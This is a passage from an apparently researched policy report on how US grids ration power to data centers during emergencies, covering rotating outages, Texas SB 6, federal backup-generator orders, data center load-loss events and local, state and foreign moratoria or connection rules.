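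6. Utilities lower the voltage on their lines, by 5 percent in Duke Energy's plan, so that many appliances draw a little less.
7. Utilities cut off groups of homes and businesses in turn. The industry calls this firm load shed, or rotating outages.

Grid operators take emergency steps in different orders. Duke lowers the voltage before it turns to backup generators, while PJM planned to lower it afterward. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's binding reliability standards, sorts these emergencies into three alert levels. At level 3, outages are imminent or under way. Before asking for level 3, an operator must have every available plant running and have used its demand response contracts, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026).

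Souder reports that PJM called on demand response, the second step, on 15 days in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight days in the ten years before. Customers who joined expecting a call every year or two may not want to stay if they are called this often, which could be part of the reason demand response offers fell in July's auction.

The last step is still rare. In July 2025 the Energy Department did estimate that the country could be short of power for 270 to 817 hours a year by 2030, up from about eight. But the department described the higher numbers as a measure of data center growth the grid couldn't serve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). It didn't expect operators to connect that much load and then black out other customers.

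### Which neighborhoods go dark

When PJM needs rotating outages, it tells each utility how many megawatts to cut. The utility's control room staff then open switches on distribution circuits, the local lines that each serve hundreds or thousands of customers. After a set time, often an hour or less, they restore those circuits and cut others.

Utilities skip circuits that serve hospitals, police and fire stations, 911 centers or water plants, so a house on the same circuit as a hospital keeps its power while one two streets away may not. Utilities usually also hold back circuits on automatic switches, which disconnect if the grid's frequency drops sharply and are the last defense against a general collapse. People who rely on medical equipment at home can usually register with their utility, but that mostly gets them a warning and doesn't guarantee supply.

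Engineers designed these plans mostly for neighborhoods, and a data center connected directly to the transmission lines isn't on any of these circuits. To cut its power, the utility would have to switch off the data center's own substation. Unless the two have agreed in advance how to do that, operators in a hurry are likely to cut the circuits they already control.

In the earlier example, 90,000 households draw 250 megawatts on the hottest evening, a data center draws 100, and the grid is 30 megawatts short. Suppose 100 of the households' megawatts are on circuits that the utility won't cut off. If it also spares the data center, it has to cut 30 of the remaining 150 megawatts, and if it rotates the outages, each home on those circuits is without power 20 percent of the time. If the data center is included in the rotation, that falls to 12 percent. If the utility cuts the data center's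 power first, the data center drops to 70 megawatts and nobody else loses power.

In Dominion's part of Virginia, data centers account for 27 percent of a record peak of about 25,000 megawatts, according to the utility's slides in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). If all customers shared a 1,000-megawatt cut in proportion to their use, each would lose 4 percent of their demand. If data centers took no part, everyone else would lose 5.4 percent.

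Utilities can't rotate outages when the cuts are very deep. In February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, Texas utilities had to cut as much as 20,000 megawatts. Many had switched off nearly every circuit without critical customers, so they couldn't rotate the outages, and some homes went without heat for days. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold. Utilities also cut power to some of the gas wells and compressors that supplied the power plants, because nobody had registered them as critical.

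### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas has since gone furthest in bringing large customers into its emergency plans. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, covers both connecting these customers to the ERCOT grid and curtailing their power use.

The connection rules apply to new or expanded sites with a total load above 75 megawatts, though the state commission may set a lower threshold. A customer pays at least $100,000 for a first study. For a 500-megawatt project, that minimum is $200 per megawatt, less than a third of SPP's maximum. The customer must also prove that it controls the site, contribute to the cost of its connection, and post security or make another financial commitment. It must disclose any similar request in Texas that might lead it to drop this one, but not a rival application in a state such as Ohio. A customer that withdraws gets its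 per-megawatt security back after paying what it owes, which weakens the deterrent to speculative requests.

The act has three ways to reduce demand in an emergency.

| Measure | Who is covered | When ERCOT can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Order to run backup generators or cut use | Sites under the 75-megawatt rules whose backup can carry at least half their demand | After using all market services except those that steady the frequency |
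| Cuts during rotating outages | Customers at transmission voltage connected after December 31, 2025 | Once outages have begun |
| Paid reductions | Customers of at least 75 megawatts | With at least 24 hours' notice of an expected emergency |

The first measure comes before rotating outages, so some data centers face cuts before homes do. But its wording seems to exclude data centers with generators that cover 40 percent of their demand, and those whose generators can export to the grid. The order also doesn't waive pollution limits, so a site whose permit doesn't allow it to run its diesel generators has to cut its electricity use instead.

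The second measure closes the gap in the outage plans. Before a new transmission-voltage customer connects, the utility must agree with it on a protocol for cutting its power in a shortage and install any switching equipment needed. Utility Dive summarized the rule as mandatory curtailment for data centers and other large, non-critical users, but the act only requires that utilities be able to cut these customers off, not that they do so before cutting off neighborhoods. The rule covers new steel mills as well as data centers, with exceptions for industrial sites where an outage would be dangerous and for critical gas facilities, some of which lost power in the 2021 blackouts.

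For the third measure, ERCOT buys reductions in electricity use through competitive bidding. Customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise can't take part. This excludes many cryptocurrency miners, who would otherwise be paid for cutbacks they would have made anyway.

The second measure doesn't apply to sites that connected by the end of 2025, and the first applies to them only if they expand. Most of the 5.9 gigawatts of large load that ERCOT counted as running in April 2026 probably connected before that cutoff. A separate part of the act covers existing power plants that start supplying a new data center next door. ERCOT studies each deal, and the commission can impose conditions. When ERCOT expects an emergency, the plant must still be able to offer the grid as much controllable capacity as it could before the deal.

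The commission has put the connection rules into practice first, through Batch Zero, but the governor's audit was still delaying new data centers in fall 2026. The curtailment rules will matter much more once those sites open.

### Rules in other places

Texas could do this partly because it didn't need FERC's approval. The state commission oversees both the grid operator and the local utilities, so Texas avoids the conflict that defeated PJM's plan to curtail new large loads first. In PJM's region, such rules are now up to the states. New Jersey gives partial protection to data centers that bring their own capacity, which assumes that others will be curtailed earlier.

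Elsewhere the order mostly depends on contracts. Before cutting power to homes, Duke cuts power to large customers that have agreed to it. In northern California, the utility PG&E prints each customer's outage block on the bill, and a large customer can avoid rotating outages by promising to reduce the load on its whole circuit by up to 15 percent each time. A 100-megawatt data center alone on its circuit would then drop up to 15 megawatts, compared with an average of 12 if it took its turn in the example.

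### Federal orders to run backup generators

The federal government has tried a quicker route, using data centers' existing generators. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order changes in how the grid runs during an emergency. Secretaries had mostly used it to let power plants exceed pollution limits for a few days. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Secretary Wright told grid operators to be ready to call on customers' backup generators too, and the department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was unused nationwide, the American Public Power Association reported.

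ERCOT received the first such order two days later, and PJM and Duke received theirs on January 26. Seven grid operators received orders that winter, and the department issued seven more orders over the summer, according to the Congressional Research Service. PJM received orders during heat waves in May, around July 2 and in mid-July, and again in September and October. The October order was PJM's ninth of the year.

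The orders allow an operator to use the generators only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert. According to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026), PJM set a threshold of 50 megawatts at a single site for the early July order and could ask utilities to disconnect a data center from the grid where the law allows. Generators at hospitals, 911 centers, water plants and gas pipelines are exempt.

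PJM has never used this authority. The Department of Energy says backup generation ran in Florida in February, but that may not have involved data centers. *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): FMPA Order No. 202-26-13* (2026), the department's summary of one of the Florida orders, covers "certain backup generating units" in a municipal power agency's area and doesn't mention data centers. The Congressional Research Service calls the extent of actual use unclear.

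The amount of power available is also uncertain. Most backup generators can't send electricity to the grid, so they help only by taking their own site off it. PJM has about 11,000 megawatts of data centers running, so they can't relieve the grid of more than that, however many generators their owners have installed. That maximum is still nearly twice the reserves of under 5,800 megawatts that PJM projected for May 18.

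Environmental critics object that the orders put reliability ahead of air quality and could expose people nearby to dangerous diesel fumes (Wittenberg 2026, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*). The orders' legal basis also became less certain in September 2026, when a federal appeals court threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from closing. The court ruled that the law covers only risks that need an immediate response. The generator orders are probably less vulnerable to a legal challenge, since they last a few days and grid operators ask for them.

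The January storm also led to the complaint, in Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026), that nearby data centers kept drawing electricity. In an ice storm, though, homes mostly lose power because trees and ice bring down local lines. Switching off a data center helps only when the grid is short of power plants or of transmission into the area, not when local lines are down.

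### When data centers all leave at once

Data centers can also endanger the grid by suddenly using much less power. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load that operators had not anticipated, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) showed that all of the lost load was data centers, at about 60 connection points served by 25 to 30 substations.

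The utility hadn't disconnected anyone. The line's protection equipment made several attempts to restore it, each causing a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second. Data center batteries can carry the servers through a dip that short, but the control systems often count the dips. After three in a minute, they move the building to its own generators, where it stays until someone switches it back by hand. Power Magazine reported that about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid on the third dip and stayed off for hours.

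A similar amount of demand dropped off the grid in February 2025, and more than twice as much did on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a cable pulled out of its fitting on another Virginia line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. The protection worked as designed, but data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the remaining lines, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM put the net loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of its customers' total use. Operators turned down power plants and brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Wharton's slides show that the data centers reconnected within half an hour.

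Nobody else lost power. The concern is that each data center that disconnected raised the voltage, making others more likely to disconnect too. If voltage or frequency rises far enough, power plants also disconnect to protect themselves, which can turn a surplus of power into a shortage. The same drop in demand would be harder to absorb on a mild spring night, when total demand is lower and data centers make up more of it.

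According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid." But disconnecting early makes sense for an owner, because switching to generators costs little and a crash could cost a great deal. Wind and solar farms caused the same trouble when their equipment was set to disconnect too easily, and PJM's members agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

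Data centers have had no binding standard. On July 16, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to file the first ones by the end of 2026. These will cover what utilities must require of data centers that connect and what data utilities must collect to model them. Rules on how deep a voltage dip data centers must ride through should follow in 2027. Meanwhile, NERC has issued its highest level of alert, which obliges the companies it regulates to act, and PJM is considering its own requirements.

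NERC's draft would register the owners and operators of sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The connection points that dropped off the grid in 2024 lost 2 to 85 megawatts each, averaging 25. Some belonged to larger campuses that would qualify, but the 50-megawatt threshold could still miss much of the load that caused the problem. Lowering it would bring in many more companies that have never dealt with a reliability regulator.

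### Who should go first?

Economists would start with the value of what each customer loses. The table uses round assumptions for an hour's outage on a hot evening and divides each customer's loss by the electricity they would have used.

| Customer | Assumption | Loss per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Draws 2.8 kilowatts and would pay $10 to avoid the outage | $3,600 |
| Assembly plant | Draws 20 megawatts and loses $200,000 of output | $10,000 |
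| AI data center that shuts down | Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included, and rents for $3 an hour | $2,100 |
| Data center on diesel generators | Pays $4 a gallon for fuel | about $290 |

If the household would pay only $5 to keep its power, it loses less than the data center that shuts down, so the case for cutting AI computing first is weaker than the estimated values alone suggest. The case for first cutting data centers that have generators is much stronger, because they lose a small fraction of what anyone else does under any plausible assumptions. The figures also leave out losses to the data center's users. Training a model can wait an hour, but cutting power to a building that hosts a city's emergency dispatch software is safe only if its backup works. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a utility that used only this measure would cut power to poor neighborhoods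 before rich ones.

Health is the better argument for protecting homes. An hour without heat or air conditioning is unpleasant for most people and dangerous for a few, but the danger climbs quickly with time, as it did in the Texas winter outages of 2021. That supports keeping rotating outages short and asking data centers to cut their grid use early, before outages become so widespread that utilities can't rotate them. Exhaust from data centers' diesel generators also does some harm, mostly to people living nearby. For a few hours a year this seems a smaller risk than a long outage in extreme heat or cold, though people living beside 20 data centers might reasonably disagree.

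Many people also feel that whoever caused the shortage should bear it, which is the best argument for PJM's rejected plan. That principle is harder to apply on a particular day. In October 2026 PJM was short of reserves because a third of its generating capacity was out of service, and in 2021 much of the Texas shortage came from frozen gas wells and power plants. Texas's cutoff date has the same weakness as PJM's plan, since it covers a factory that opened in 2026 but not a data center that opened in 2025.

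Contracts give data centers their best argument against losing power first. An owner with firm service pays the same price for capacity as everyone else, and its lenders and tenants have relied on that service. Cutting its power first without compensation would charge it for reliability it doesn't get. But this argument applies only to the share of supply the owner paid for. PJM's reserves for 2028/29 are well below target, so no firm customer will get the reliability PJM aims for, and firm contracts have never ruled out rotating outages.

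Texas's cutoff date is sensible for new customers, who have little reason to complain if they sign knowing the terms. But it leaves out older sites, many of which have generators that could run at little cost. The act's paid program has no cutoff date, so ERCOT could pay these sites to take part, and its other customers would presumably cover the cost.

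## Can towns and states refuse data centers?

Towns, counties and states can refuse to host data centers, and by late 2026 hundreds had done so, usually through a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or connecting new ones. Local bans have delayed much less construction than you might expect from their number, and they do little to hold down electricity bills where the power market is regional. They seem most useful for giving governments time to write better terms.

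### The legal tools

Most local refusals rest on zoning, the rules on what an owner may build on each piece of land. Where the rules allow data centers "by right," county staff must approve any plan that meets the written standards, without a vote by elected officials. Where the rules require a special permit, officials hold a hearing and can attach conditions or turn the project down, though they generally need reasons that would survive a lawsuit. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, ended by-right approval in March 2025. Neighboring Prince William County moved to do the same in September 2026, according to *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local rules (Urbano, 2026). The same week, Woodford County passed Kentucky's first permanent ban on data centers.

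A moratorium pauses applications while officials rewrite the zoning rules. State law determines whether a town may pass one. The council typically has to record findings that its current rules don't cover the problem, that waiting to act would do harm, and that it will use the time to write new rules. Perkins Coie (2026), a law firm, describes study periods of 45 days to a year, covering matters such as generator noise, substations and who pays for grid improvements. Edmond, Oklahoma, stops accepting rezoning and building-permit applications, and its council voted 5–0 in November to continue until June 30, 2027, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Memphis's council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5. Boise passed its moratorium with no application pending.

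A town can also allow data centers but limit their noise or water use. Greenwood County, South Carolina, requires closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, according to the cooling company Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*. Cooling without evaporating water generally takes more electricity, especially on hot days, so a town that protects its water this way may add to the region's peak electricity demand.

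Utilities generally must serve customers in their territory who meet their terms, but a city or cooperative that owns its utility sets more of those terms itself. In 2018, Plattsburgh, New York, stopped approving new cryptocurrency mining operations for 18 months. Miners had pushed its municipal utility past a fixed allotment of cheap hydropower, and every customer shared the cost of buying the rest at market prices. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, the public utilities board has suspended acceptance of water that data centers flush from their cooling systems.

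Withholding tax breaks is the mildest tool because it can make a project less profitable but doesn't forbid it. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that requires their consent for tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation.

### What courts have done

In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe didn't automatically oblige the government to compensate landowners. But it suggested that pauses of more than a year deserve extra suspicion, which may be why so many data center moratoria last a year or less.

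Some states give towns less power to refuse. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that towns lack the power to impose moratoria on land development, and the state also expects each municipality to allow every lawful use somewhere within its borders. Michigan similarly bars towns from excluding a use for which there is a demonstrated need. A town in either state that bans data centers entirely risks a lawsuit. A developer who has a building permit and has started work usually has a vested right to finish, whatever the council decides later.

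Residents can also sue to block data centers. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided Prince William County's rezoning of about 2,100 acres for the Digital Gateway, a plan for as many as 37 data centers, because the county hadn't advertised the hearing properly. The developers appealed. Few of the 2026 moratoria seem to have led to a court ruling, probably because most would expire before a case could finish.

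### Three places that tried

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a $7 billion campus that the developer Related Digital planned for OpenAI and Oracle. Within days the developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding data centers. The board settled in October, allowing the 1.4-gigawatt campus to go ahead. The developer accepted limits on noise and water and promised about $14 million, mostly for fire services and farmland preservation. That is 0.2 percent of the campus's announced cost, but the board had little bargaining power left because a court might have approved the project with no conditions.

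Tucson, Arizona, refused a data center and was not overruled, but the project continued outside the city limits. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex a 290-acre site so that the data center, called Project Blue, could use city water. It offered to pay for an 18-mile pipeline to carry recycled wastewater. The council voted 7–0 against annexation in August 2025. Beale then switched to air cooling and kept the site, which Pima County's supervisors had already approved. In December, state regulators approved the project's power contract with Tucson Electric Power, the city's utility. The council kept city water out of the project but lost the pipeline and the chance to set terms, and Tucson residents still share a grid with the data center.

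Janesville, Wisconsin, owns the proposed data center site, a former General Motors assembly plant that closed in 2008. Early in 2026 the city council was considering a proposal from Viridian Partners for an 800-megawatt, 11-building campus costing about $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections. Opponents gathered support for a measure requiring a public vote on any project there costing more than $450 million, and voters approved it on November 3. If voters reject a plan, any new plan needs another referendum. The measure gives residents a much stronger position than Saline Township had, partly because the city owns the land. But a company will probably hesitate to spend millions on design before a vote it may lose, so the site could stay empty.

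### How many refusals, and how many blocked projects?

The published counts of local refusals differ because they count different things.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites a count by the nonprofit Good Jobs First of more than 54 local moratoria adopted by about May 2026. The investment firm Interconnected Capital tracks announcements from January 2023 onward (*Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag*), and its dashboard went from 55 active moratoria in April to 183 in August (*Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*). *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total of more than 300 by the end of June, but that includes permanent bans and goes back to 2023, so some of its pauses have presumably expired. By October, ABC 10 News San Diego put the number of towns, cities and counties with pauses at nearly 500 (*Nearly 500 communities across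 the country have paused data centers*, 2026).

Some tallies are even looser. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports at least 26 measures in the state since June, but these include resolutions and proposals that have not passed. All the counts show that refusals multiplied in 2026.

None of them measures how much construction has stopped. SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and estimated in October that three would probably be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts in moratorium areas, while 38 gigawatts are due to open in 2027. A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the site, blocks a permit the project still needs, and lasts past the date when the developer needs that permit. Most moratoriums don't meet all three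 conditions.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, adds up the dollar value of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its total for the second quarter of 2025 was $98 billion, about three quarters of it only delayed. The figures use announced costs, and a developer can announce a campus before it has financing or a tenant. The group sells its latest report, on the second quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) stresses that governments now act before any project arrives. Both methods would miss any projects that this deters developers from proposing.

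SemiAnalysis's clients include investors who want the buildout to continue, and Data Center Watch's business depends on political risk looking serious. Its project-by-project check is still the better guide to 2027, but it left out the Texas permit freeze.

### Governors and legislatures

State governments can stop far more than towns can, mostly because developers need state environmental permits.

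| State | Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill LD 307 | New sites of 20 megawatts or more, until November 2027 | Vetoed by the governor in April |
| New York | Executive Order 62 | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | In force since July 14 |
| New York | Responsible Data Center Development Act | Permits for sites above 20 megawatts, for a year | Passed in June; on its way to the governor |
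| Texas | Governor's audit and permit freeze | Grid approvals since August, environmental permits since September | In force |
| Oregon | Governor's freeze | State land, then air and water-discharge permits | In force until July 1, 2027 |
| Ohio | Citizens' petition for a permanent ban | Sites of 25 megawatts or more | Apparently not on the November ballot |

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it lacked an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that badly wanted jobs. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that Good Jobs First had counted moratorium bills in at least 12 states this year. No moratorium bill seems to have become law so far, so the statewide pauses in force all come from governors and their agencies.

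New York's order stops the state's environment department from reviewing applications for new hyperscale data centers that were incomplete when it took effect, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* reports that the order doesn't affect local permits and exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The state is writing a general study of data centers' environmental effects, and the pause ends once it finalizes its standards. *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, says the state will also require data centers to pay more for energy or supply their own. The state may have developers pay into an insurance pool against speculative loads, an idea similar to New Jersey's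 charge for stranded costs. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion.

The legislature's bill is stricter. It passed 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Its sponsor says it would also create separate electricity and water rate classes for data centers (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). The separate electricity rate would probably matter more to households than the extra year of the pause. Dalban (2026) reported on December 2 in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that many upstate residents want Hochul to sign the bill.

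Texas matters most for total US data center capacity. On September 21 the state froze environmental permits for data centers, on top of the audit of its connection queue. On-site gas plants need air permits, so new projects can't use them to get around the queue. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect Texas to provide close to 30 percent of the US capacity that opens in 2028. They had called a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast, and the November election made a long freeze more likely.

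### The November elections

Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising a moratorium on data center approvals until the state passes new protections. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027. The pause would last about eight months if approvals stay frozen until the session ends, or close to a year if they stay frozen until new rules take effect. Republicans still control the state Senate, so Hinojosa will need a deal with them.

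Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centers, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), a newsletter from Cleanview, which sells project data. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centers, 41 percent of the national total. That total is therefore about 390 gigawatts, more than twice the grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect data centers to need in 2030, so much of the 41 percent would never have been built anyway. The 56.7 gigawatts already under construction are less likely to be affected, and most of the winners promised pauses only until new rules are ready.

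Georgia may see the more lasting change. Its governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause new data center construction, and Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the state utility commission. The commission sets the terms that Georgia Power offers data centers, so it can change what households pay without blocking construction.

Local ballots were even more lopsided, with voters favoring limits in 40 of 41 contests on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 measures that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. In December, voters were due to decide on two bond measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, and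 a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

The 41 places weren't a random sample. Ohio had 21 of the contests, and opponents had often campaigned for months to get a question on the ballot. Nine of the 41 votes were non-binding. Several of the Ohio bans cover only sites above 25 megawatts, so smaller data centers remain legal there (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

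### Is it about the bills?

Opposition extends well beyond the places that voted. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reported. In a Gallup survey in March, 70 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community, nearly half of them strongly, according to the website Live in the Future. Neither figure shows how much of the opposition comes from electricity prices.

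In a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey, just under 40 percent of adults said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. About as many said the same about the environment, and 30 percent said it about life for people nearby. Around a quarter said data centers were mostly good for local jobs. Local officials raise a similar mix of complaints. Marshalltown, Iowa, cited electricity, water, wastewater, noise, emergency response and traffic, among other issues, when it passed its pause.

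Distrust of AI is harder to separate from other objections, because it probably makes people less willing to put up with noise or higher bills when they see little benefit in return. If so, even a tariff that fully protected households from higher bills would reduce the opposition but not end it.

### Congress

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026, would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the bill has gained little support, partly because members of both parties worry about falling behind China. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has since called for a national moratorium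 too. Democrats won both chambers in November, so he is in line to lead that committee. President Trump could veto any bill.

Less has been written down about the opposite proposal, to override local refusals. In October 2025 former senator Kyrsten Sinema told officials in Chandler, Arizona, that federal preemption was coming and that they should approve a data center while they could still set the conditions. The council rejected the project 7–0 in December. That month President Trump signed an order seeking a federal law to displace many state AI laws, but the order exempted state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. FERC also left siting to the states in June 2026.

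Congress could override local law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets towns zone cell towers but requires them to decide within a reasonable time, give written reasons backed by evidence, and not shut out service altogether. A similar law for data centers would turn many moratoria into short delays. The federal government can also lease its own land for data centers, where local zoning generally doesn't apply.

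### Does a refusal lower bills?

Suppose a county of 20,000 households in PJM's region has to decide whether to allow the 100-megawatt data center from earlier examples. In July's auction, data centers raised other customers' capacity costs by about $4.2 billion, or roughly $196,000 for each megawatt of data centers in the forecast. At that average, the county's data center would cost the region's other customers about $20 million a year. A household with a 2-kilowatt peak would pay 27 cents of that, and all the county's households together would pay about $5,400.

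Even $5,400 is probably too much to expect from a refusal. The July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short and cleared at the price cap, so taking 100 megawatts out of the forecast would not have changed the price. Even a state that refused 2,000 megawatts would have closed less than a third of the gap. A refusal would still leave the grid with slightly more reserve, which would help in a shortage. But if the data center goes to the next county instead, bills would not change at all.

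Plattsburgh's pause made more sense as a way to protect bills, because both the cheap power and the cost of running out of it were local. State pauses fall in between. New York and most of Texas each have their own grid operator, so savings there mostly stay in the state. Maine shares a market with five other states, and Maryland shares one with 12 others and Washington, D.C., so their savings would be spread more widely. Data center requests in New York's queue totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. That is about a third of the state's peak demand.

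Whether refused projects move is less well documented. The project Tucson refused did not have to change sites. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while new facilities are increasingly going to rural ones. Bans may be pushing projects outward, but rural land is also cheaper and closer to big transmission lines.

### What a refusal gives up

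The same county would give up a lot of tax revenue by refusing. If the buildings are worth $1 billion and the county taxes them at 1 percent, it gets $10 million a year, or $500 per household, and several times that if it also taxes the chips. So a county can sensibly approve a data center that makes the region as a whole worse off. Loudoun County gets nearly 40 percent of its general revenue from data centers and has repeatedly cut its tax rate on homes.

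States often give up part of the tax revenue from data centers through exemptions. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state about $930 million in fiscal 2023, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul wants to repeal her state's exemption for very large sites. A county can therefore gain substantially from data centers while the state loses revenue.

Data centers create few permanent jobs for the size of the investment. The 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center building employs about 50 people full time, though construction takes around 1,500 workers at its peak. It also attributed 74,000 jobs across the state to the industry, mostly from construction, which last only while companies keep building. Project Blue's backers promised Tucson about 180 permanent jobs. Even 50 jobs and a large taxpayer may be worth some noise to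 a town like Jay, which has lost its mill.

### Does a pause win better terms?

AEP Ohio's halt on new data center connections is the best evidence that a temporary refusal can win better terms. The halt lasted until regulators approved the utility's data center tariff. It worked because the utility knew which terms it wanted and could withhold connections until it got them.

Few towns have that much control. Barkin and colleagues think developers can meet most of the conditions politicians ask for, such as paying for grid upgrades or changing the cooling design, and that Amazon and Google are starting to drop the secrecy agreements that have angered residents. A town could ask for all of these before approving a site. New York plans to give localities a formula for opening these negotiations, which should help officials who have never dealt with such a large company.

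Short pauses can also run out before the rules are ready. Marshalltown's four-month pause began in August. On November 9, the council debated the proposed zoning for more than three hours and sent part of it back to the planning commission.

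## How do other countries ration grid connections?

Ireland's grid operator and Singapore's government blocked most new data centers for years, then had to decide which ones to allow. The Netherlands and Great Britain have mostly kept their connection queues open, but the queues have grown so long that regulators now decide which projects move up.

### Ireland: bring your own power plant

Data centers used 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. Homes used 28 percent in 2025. Data centers accounted for more than three quarters of the growth in national use over those ten years.

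Most of Ireland's data centers are around Dublin, where high-voltage lines from the 1970s and 1980s had plenty of spare capacity. By 2021 most of it was gone. That November the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator, told the grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the system. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the law firm William Fry says its criteria were strict enough to amount to one. The head of the state's investment agency complained, but at the start of 2022 the transmission operator, EirGrid, confirmed that new data centers in Dublin would have to wait until 2028, the broadcaster RTÉ reported.

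Data centers' power use nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025 despite the closure, because companies that already had contracts kept filling their buildings. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts contracted data center demand at 2 gigawatts, while the sector drew about 0.9 on average in 2025. Use could therefore double again even if Ireland refused every new applicant. The CRU cites a forecast that data centers will reach 31 percent of national demand by 2034 on existing contracts alone. That forecast already looks high, because it projected 9.4 terawatt-hours of use in 2025 and meters recorded 7.7, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same sites.

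In December 2025 the CRU replaced the old criteria with a new policy. A data center with a connection of about 10 megawatts or more must now meet three main conditions:

- It must provide new generation or storage nearby, with enough credited capacity to cover its whole connection, and that plant must sell into the wholesale market.
- Within six years of opening, it must get at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland.
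- The grid companies must find that its location has room.

A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts needs about 700,000 megawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year to meet the renewable condition. If Irish wind farms produce 30 percent of their maximum output on average, supplying that electricity takes roughly 270 megawatts of turbines. The data center also needs gas plants or batteries credited with close to 100 megawatts, minus the capacity credited to the wind turbines.

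This is a stricter form of the plan that FERC rejected for PJM, because Ireland won't connect a data center at all unless it brings matching capacity. Under EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026), the plant has to be ready no later than the data center, so households don't wait several summers for it. If the plant later fails and the owner has no credible replacement, EirGrid can reduce the data center's connection or cut it off. In return, data centers that comply are exempt from the mandatory cuts grid companies can impose on large customers in an emergency, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

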